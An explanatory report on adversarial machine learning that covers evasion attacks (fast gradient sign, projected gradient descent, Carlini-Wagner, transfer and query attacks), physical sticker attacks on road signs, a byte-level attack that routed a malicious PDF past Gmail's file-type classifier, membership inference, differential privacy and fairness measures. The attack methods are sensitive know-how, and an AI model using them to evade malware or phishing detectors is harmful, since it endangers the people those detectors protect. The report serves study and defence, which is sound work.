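# Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning: Reliability, Privacy and Fairness of Learned Models

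## Classifiers, their attackers, and how harm is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker can fool a trained model without changing it by using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations that make the model misclassify them. An attacker can also tamper with the data the model learns from, which is called data poisoning.

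This report covers privacy and fairness alongside robustness because attacks and defences both change how much a model depends on individual records and on particular groups of people. A defence that makes a model harder to fool can therefore also change how much the model reveals about its training data and who is affected by its mistakes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that it may be impossible to maximise robustness, privacy and fairness in one system.

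### A loan classifier

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a lender might use one to predict which applicants will repay. The description in this example is four numbers (income, debt, years in the current job and missed payments), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the labels are "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most likely one. To build the classifier, the lender collects a training set of past applicants whose outcomes it knows, then runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit those outcomes.

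Fitting a model requires a loss, which is a score for how wrong a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. If the model estimates a 90% chance that an applicant will repay and she does, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If she defaults, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

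The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training repeats one small step many thousands of times. The algorithm computes the gradient on a random batch of training records and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The same calculus works on inputs. Anyone who holds the weights fixed and takes the slope of the loss with respect to the applicant's four numbers learns which of them to nudge, and in which direction, to change the verdict. Most evasion attacks start from there.

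Carlini, Chien and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that a large enough network can fit its training set perfectly. A model's good score on the applicants it was trained on therefore proves little, so the lender keeps some records out of training and measures accuracy on those. This test accuracy predicts future performance only if future applicants come from the same distribution as the test records. Biggio, Corona and colleagues observed in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017) that security applications routinely break this condition, since spammers rewrite their emails to get past the filter. An applicant who finds out that the lender's model relies heavily on years in the current job has a similar incentive.

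More random testing doesn't solve the problem, because an adversary searches for failures that random trials are unlikely to find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared deliberate distortions with random noise on images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. Distortions about 0.06 in size, computed for a particular network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable to a person.

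### Threat models

An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the training data. Some attacks, such as backdoors, require both. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, then later adds that trigger to an input.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much, and what they want. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can always win, for instance by replacing the whole image.

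Attackers have different goals. A loan applicant wants one particular error, a mistaken approval, while a saboteur might be content with any error. Likewise, some poisoners want to ruin the model in general, and others want it to get one chosen case wrong.

Attacks are usually classed by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its weights, while in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and read the answers. Many cases fall in between. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the type of classifier but has neither its weights nor its training set, and who gathers similar data to train a substitute to practise on. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the white-box case, a rule they borrow from cryptography, where nobody relies on an algorithm staying secret. A defence that withstands an attacker with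 full knowledge also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

Vassilev and colleagues list the kinds of access an attacker may have: control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the test-time inputs or the source code, and the ability to send queries. The applicant controls her own form. A broker who sells the lender old loan records controls rows of the training set, which is a much stronger position. The application can also constrain the attacker. In the malware detection task that Biggio and colleagues studied, an attacker could add content to a PDF file but could not feasibly remove any.

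The perturbation budget is the largest change that the threat model allows to an input. Researchers usually state it as a norm, a single number for the size of a list of changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest individual change, ignoring signs. The l-2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one applicant shifts her four numbers by +0.04, −0.03, 0 and 0, the l-infinity norm is 0.04 and the l-2 norm is √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05. If a second applicant shifts all four by 0.03, the l-infinity norm is 0.03 and the l-2 norm is 0.06, so her change is smaller than the first applicant's by the l-infinity norm but larger by the l-2 norm. For images, a common l-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range.

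These budgets are convenient, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call them highly limited and a poor match for real threats, since a malware author doesn't care how much a file changes as long as it still runs. They defend keeping the budgets because the limits are exact and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too. For poisoning, the natural budget is the number or share of training records the attacker controls.

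### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each input within the budget. If the lender's model gets 900 of 1,000 test applicants right, and an attacker can flip 350 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 55%.

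Researchers usually can't measure robust accuracy exactly, because finding the worst possible change to every input takes too much computation. Instead, they run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for defences, therefore treats the result as an upper bound, which better attacks can only lower.

### What a model reveals about its training data

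Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive information. If the lender trained a model only on customers in debt restructuring, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person was restructuring debt. Carlini, Chien and colleagues define the attack as a game. A trainer builds a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and must say which kind of record it is.

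The simplest attack relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on records in the training set, so an unusually low loss suggests a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the images it should most reliably identify as members, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at identifying non-members but not members.

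For this reason they recommend reporting two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attack that flags 30 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members has a true-positive rate of 3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Average accuracy does not show this kind of success. One attack might identify a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guess blindly about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first does anyone real damage. The loss attack on CIFAR-10 had a true-positive rate of 0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

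Many papers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy, because more than half of it can come from false-positive rates that no attacker could use. *LeakBoost* (2026), an attack paper, still uses the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates as a main measure and reports AUC as a supplement.

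Model inversion is a different kind of leak, in which the attacker uses the model to reconstruct what training examples of a class look like. For the loan model, the result would be a profile of the typical defaulter, which describes nobody in particular. In a face-recognition system, each class is one person, so the reconstruction looks like that person. Vassilev and colleagues note that the output resembles the training images but is not a copy of any of them.

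Differential privacy works from the other end, as a guarantee about the training procedure instead of a score for one attack. Let M be a training algorithm that uses some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 2,981 at ε = 8. A common relaxation allows the probability to exceed this limit by a small number δ, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the probability of an accidental leak beyond what ε permits.

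The definition directly limits membership inference. An attacker flagging a record is one of the outcomes it covers, so (leaving δ aside) the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 0.27%. With ε = 8 the limit is 298%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. Large values are still common. Vassilev and colleagues cite ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US Census release, a factor of over 300 million. They add that the theory covers the worst case and is often loose, so the actual privacy in practice is hard to estimate. Training algorithms usually reach the guarantee by adding noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

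### Who bears the errors

Two models with the same accuracy can distribute their mistakes very differently. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions, here approvals, to be the same for both groups.

| All applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 50 |
| Group B | 32 | 68 |

The rates are 50% and 32%, so the model misses demographic parity by 18 percentage points. Equal opportunity concerns only people who truly belong to the positive class, here those who would repay. Say there are 60 in group A and 40 in group B.

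| Applicants who would repay | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 15 |
| Group B | 30 | 10 |

Both rates are 75%, so the same model satisfies equal opportunity exactly. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In one of their examples, people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one. They also defined a stricter version, equalized odds, which requires equal false-positive rates too. The model fails it because it approves 5 of the 40 future defaulters in group A (12.5%) and 2 of the 60 in group B (3.3%).

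The measures conflict whenever the groups repay at different rates. A perfect predictor would approve 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, which would satisfy equal opportunity but violate demographic parity. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this drawback of demographic parity as the motivation for equalized odds. A claim that an attack made a model less fair is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure, though this doesn't settle which measure a lender should use.

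### Early history

The practical problem came from spam. At a conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use a second learning filter to beat a learning spam filter. He sent 10,000 messages to one user, recorded which got through, and so learned which added words would get a message past the filter. Dalvi and colleagues analysed evasion of linear spam filters the same year. Theoretical work on poisoning is older, going back to Kearns and Li in 1988. Vassilev and colleagues list that work under evasion, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) places it with attacks on training data. Practical poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters.

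Linear filters were easy targets, and in 2013 two groups independently showed that more complex models were vulnerable too. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines (a family of classifiers that can draw curved boundaries) and small neural networks, including detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered a set of photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, but the image network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Both groups used the gradient of the model under attack to optimise their changes.

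## How an attacker finds a small change that fools a classifier

An evasion attack reverses the aim of training, changing the input to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. Let x be the input, y its true label and δ the list of changes. The attacker wants to

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm and ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t (a targeted attack) minimises loss(x + δ, t) instead. For a deep network nobody can usually solve either problem exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks. The attacks below are all approximate searches, and they differ mainly in how much computation they spend.

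### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest of them, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The sign function turns each positive slope into +1 and each negative slope into −1. Only the sign matters because an l-infinity budget limits the change to each input separately, so the attacker can change every input by the full amount.

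Some arithmetic shows why this works so well. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, with the signs at random. A budget of 8/255 lets each input change by about 0.031. An attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

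3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. Most of the pushes cancel. A sum of n random +1s and −1s typically has a size of about √n, so the typical shift is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

This is 55 times smaller, although every input has changed by the same amount as before. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, the chosen change can lower an image's probability from 70% to 47% and flip the label. The random change typically moves the probability by less than half a percentage point.

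The gap widens with the number of inputs, n, because the chosen shift grows in proportion to n while the typical random shift grows in proportion to √n. With four inputs, as in the loan classifier, the chosen shift would be only twice the typical random one.

For a linear score like this, the one-step method finds the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They suspected that deep networks behave linearly enough for the method to work on them too, which is one of several explanations for adversarial examples. On all ten digits, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was large, at 0.25 of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Training the network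 on randomly altered digits barely helped, with error rates under attack of 86.2% for one kind of random noise and 90.4% for another.

### Many small steps

The one-step method assumes that the slope at the original image holds all the way to the edge of the budget. In a deep network the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which credits the method to Madry and colleagues, gives the update rule as

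x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. With an l-infinity budget, the projection clips each input separately. For example, a pixel might start at brightness 0.500, with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.010. If the slope stays positive, the first three steps raise the pixel to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth would take it to 0.540, but the projection cuts it back to 0.531. If the slope later turns negative, the pixel moves back down, a correction the one-step method can't make.

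Attackers usually run the search several times from random starting points within the budget and keep the best result, in case one run gets stuck on a low peak. Madry and colleagues found that runs from many different starting points ended at similar peaks. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts that they concluded from this that projected gradient descent is the strongest possible attack using gradients alone, though they inferred this from the networks they tried and did not prove it. The method also needs more computation, since their attacks took between 7 and 100 steps and each step required a new gradient. It has nevertheless become the standard attack for testing defences.

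### The smallest change that works

With projected gradient descent, the attacker sets a budget and looks for a failure inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from the failure and looked for the smallest change that produces it, a formulation that goes back to Szegedy and colleagues:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model giving x + δ the label t

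The difficulty is that the model either gives the label or doesn't, so this condition has no slope for the search to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and minimised a weighted sum:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ)

They compared seven versions of f and adopted one that uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. It subtracts the target label's logit from the highest logit among the other labels, and replaces any negative result with zero. If a network gives a photograph its highest logit, 9.2, for "cat" and 6.0 for the target "dog", f is 3.2. It falls to zero once the logit for "dog" is at least as high as every other logit.

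The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the search changes the image more than it needs to reach the target label. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for a good value of c separately for each image, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. They also rewrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search could change w freely and still produce a valid image.

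The choice of f affected how much the attack had to change the image. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the average l-2 size of the change was 3.47 with the logit version and 4.35 with one built on cross-entropy. The cross-entropy version had almost no slope near the original image, and the slope then grew exponentially on the way to the target, so no single value of c suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a published defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

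They built versions of the attack for the l-2, l-infinity and l-0 norms. The l-0 norm counts how many inputs change, not by how much. This count doesn't have a usable slope, so their l-0 attack runs the l-2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contributed least, until the l-2 attack fails with the pixels that remain.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can attack a substitute model and submit the altered input to the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models trained for the same task often fail on the same altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two networks for handwritten digits, one of them trained on attacked images to make it more resistant. Images altered to fool the ordinary network also fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, and images altered to fool the resistant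 network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Attacking several substitutes at once makes success more likely, since a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

The attacker can instead query the target repeatedly. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can change one input value slightly, measure how much the probabilities change, and so estimate one entry of the gradient. Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image this way takes about 3,072 queries, so practical attacks use fewer by changing many values at once in random directions. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original image, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

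But query counts are a poor guide to how hard an attack is. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest in which teams rewrote ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. The detectors returned only a probability of phishing. Four teams evaded all seven with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, with 320, were two people with detailed knowledge of HTML who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they were watching their rivals' scores. The person who used 608 finished on day 12, and the team with 9,982 had probably left most of the work to a script.

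### Inputs that must obey rules

Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, but the same isn't true of a loan application or a computer program. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) handles this in projected gradient descent by having the projection enforce both the limit on the size of the change and the rules that make an input valid. Simple rules are easy to add. For example, if a loan applicant can't erase her missed payments, the attack keeps that number fixed.

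Inputs are harder to attack when they depend on each other. If the lender's form also included the ratio of debt to income, a gradient step that changed debt and the ratio independently would describe an applicant who can't exist. Attackers face the same problem with network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that these detectors' inputs are so correlated and constrained that gradient attacks are largely impractical.

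Files are easier to attack because most formats have room for content that does nothing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identified the type of each Gmail attachment so that it could be sent to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner for that type, which may miss the malware. Magika looks at only 1,536 bytes, taken from the start, middle and end of the file.

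Bytes are whole numbers, so the attack can't adjust them by arbitrarily small amounts. It uses the gradient to pick out the most influential bytes, tries replacement values for them, keeps the best one and repeats. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90% of files when the attack ignored whether they would still open. The researchers then changed only bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as comments in PDFs and file names inside ZIP archives, and needed 13 bytes to reach the same success rate on seven common formats. They counted bytes to compare attacks and defences, but a real attacker wouldn't need to keep the number low.

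With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through the live service to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They first had to pick a sample that popular antivirus programs already missed and remove the .pdf extension, because the extension would have sent the file to the PDF scanner.

Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published, so the attackers had white-box access to a system in daily use. Keeping the weights secret would have helped only partly. A transfer attack from one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time against a retrained copy with ten changed bytes, and adding more substitutes brought the success rate close to the white-box rate. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time.

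### Printed objects

A physical attack has to work after the change has been printed and then photographed from different angles. The attacker can't alter the background, and changes too faint for the camera to pick up are useless. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) minimised the average loss for the target label over many photographs of the same road sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, with some variation added by cropping and brightening the images on a computer. They used a mask to confine the changes to patches on the sign that looked like graffiti, and a penalty to discourage colours that a printer can't reproduce.

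They put the resulting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph from the stationary test, which covered 15 combinations of distance and angle. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It labelled the same sign without stickers correctly in every frame. But the researchers had built the classifier, knew its weights, and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With semi-random cropping, the classifier gave the chosen label 70% of the time, although it still got the sign wrong 90% of the time.

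Commercial cars have proved much harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands, using stickers designed on substitute recognition models to hide stop signs and speed limits. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

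One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If it works 85% of the time at each of ten independent moments, it works at all ten about 20% of the time. (Successive video frames are not independent, so the true figure would be higher.) The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the car detects a fake sign 15% of the time at each moment, it would detect it at least once over ten such moments in about 80% of attempts.

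More recent experiments have attacked other parts of a vision system. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches shown on a phone screen to a physical driving platform. In one of two test environments, the average steering angle was +1.4° without a patch and −20.5° with a patch designed to turn the vehicle left, with a peak of −50°. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from an overhead camera. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.51% on average. When the patches were printed, one on the roof worked better because it was consistently visible. Simulated results are therefore weak evidence of how well a printed patch will work, or even of which design will work better.

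### Whether real attackers use gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues object that most of this research concerns attacks that criminals have little reason to use. They examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of these pages and found 100 that might plausibly have been adversarial examples. The phishers had used crude methods that don't require computing a gradient. They had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16.

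The authors concede that they can't be certain how a given page was made. Their sample also contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any gradient attack good enough to make the detector misclassify a page with high confidence.

Their economic argument, which doesn't depend on that sample, is that a criminal will choose the cheapest method that works. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked why his firm should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already get past detection. The classifier is also rarely the only obstacle. Facebook's spam defences have four layers, and the content classifier is the last. The first blocks automated activity, including the rapid queries that many black-box attacks need. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against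 Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

Defenders of worst-case testing reply that the tests are useful whether or not criminals ever run them. If no change within a given budget can flip a prediction, no simpler method within that budget can either. If a test does find a failure, someone may find the same weakness by trial and error. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran research detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and studied 6,000 of the failures by hand. They then altered the logos of 110 well-known websites, using both visible edits, such as new colours, and computed perturbations. Both kinds of change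 seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos.

The reply holds, though, only if the worst-case test's budget includes simple attacks. Removing a logo or blurring it heavily changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a detector could pass the standard test and still fail against the phishers' usual tricks.

The Gmail case also weakens the objection. Evading a specialised malware scanner normally takes laborious changes to the malware, and Nasr and colleagues found it easier to fool the network that chooses the scanner. A gradient attack was practical here, and anyone could have downloaded the network's weights. However, Nasr and colleagues are researchers, and they agree that there are very few known cases of criminals doing the same.

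## Why small changes can alter a prediction

Every attack described so far relies on a direction in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the model's output. Researchers disagree about why trained classifiers have such directions, and their explanations have different consequences for defence. Some imply that a robust classifier must be less accurate, while others imply that it only needs more data or a larger network.

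### Many small effects

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the arithmetic behind their one-step attack, in which thousands of tiny input changes add up because they all push a linear score in the same direction. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the supposedly extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The linear explanation is simpler, and it also explains why linear classifiers are vulnerable.

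The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a geometric explanation. If a linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, the l-2 distance from x to the boundary between the two labels is |w·x| / ‖w‖. If the weights point in a random direction and x has d components, this distance is typically about 1/√d of the length of x. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 components, that is 1/55, so a change of about 2% can be enough to alter the label. Trained weights don't point in random directions, though, so high dimension makes small adversarial changes possible but not inevitable. For a change to be adversarial, the input must also still belong to its original class.

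*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether deep networks are linear around an input. Its method finds the exact points along a line at which a network switches from one linear piece to the next. Ordinary inputs and their attacked versions lay on different pieces, and the direction of the one-step attack crossed more pieces than a random direction. This refutes the linear explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. A weaker version remains possible because small effects can still add up across many pieces if the slopes mostly agree. But neither version explains why training would produce a model in which so many small effects add up.

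### Patterns that are useful but fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that small changes can alter a prediction because the small effects carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a model learns both kinds.

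Their main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. It has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label for it, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary trained network labels it "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
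4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

One version of the experiment used random new labels. The other used a fixed substitute for each class, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into broad classes such as dogs and birds.

| Training data | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
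|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with fixed labels is more striking because the visible content of those images is misleading. A network that learned to label dog-shaped things "cat" would get real dogs wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also hold for unaltered photographs.

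Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image so that it kept only the features used by a network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images had good accuracy on unaltered images and some robustness to attacks, although its training included no attacked images. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had almost no robustness.

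The account also explains why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data will find similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-label images. Attacks made for the original network most often fooled the types that had learned most from these images.

### Replies to the features account

Gabriel Goh replied that the perturbations might leak a little robust information about the new label. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found such leakage in the random-label data, but only enough to account for a small amount of accuracy. When each class is given a fixed new label, the robust features are associated with the wrong class, so a model that relied on them would be less accurate.

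Preetum Nakkiran's reply limits the claim more seriously. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore don't use non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept this. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

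*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the further objection that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This is a stricter test of usefulness than predicting one set of labels. If non-robust features failed it, they would be less interesting as descriptions of the world, but a classifier trained only to predict labels would still learn them.

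*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) supports the basic claim without using attacks to build the data. Prach and Lampert considered the definition of Ilyas and colleagues too general, since it counts any function as a feature. They looked only at linear directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images, ranked by how much the images vary along each. After they removed the top 512 of the 3,072 directions, only about 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% clean accuracy. With only the bottom 1,024 directions, which held 0.02% of the variation, clean accuracy was still 39%. A small perturbation can overwrite signals this faint, so a robust classifier can't use them.

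The strongest directions were much less helpful. A network using the top 16, which held about 72% of the variation, could fit the training images almost perfectly but got only 43% of test images right. In 2026, Torp, Smith and Breuer trained face-recognition networks to favour non-robust features as a privacy defence, and the networks remained accurate (*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*).

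### When accuracy rules out robustness

If a model gains accuracy from non-robust features, making it robust may cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data this cost is unavoidable. They imagined a task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p, and is the opposite of the label otherwise.
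- Each of many weak features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to get more than 95% accuracy.

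Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but enough to move the average of the weak ones from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features of a +1 example then look exactly like those of a −1 example.

The proof uses this resemblance. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees. Then

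clean error = p × A + (1 − p) × B

Take a +1 example whose strong feature agrees with the label. After the attack, it is indistinguishable from a clean −1 example whose strong feature disagrees. The classifier gets the attacked example right only by answering +1, which would be an error on its clean lookalike. Its accuracy on attacked examples of this kind is therefore B. By the same argument, its accuracy is A on attacked examples whose strong feature disagrees, so

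accuracy under this attack = p × B + (1 − p) × A

Because p is at least one half, the second expression can't be more than p/(1 − p) times the first. Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under this one attack, which gives the theorem:

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
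| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the result in the first row. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. However, the theorem assumes that p is below 1 and that the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages.

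### Whether real images are like this

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image sets do not meet these conditions. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

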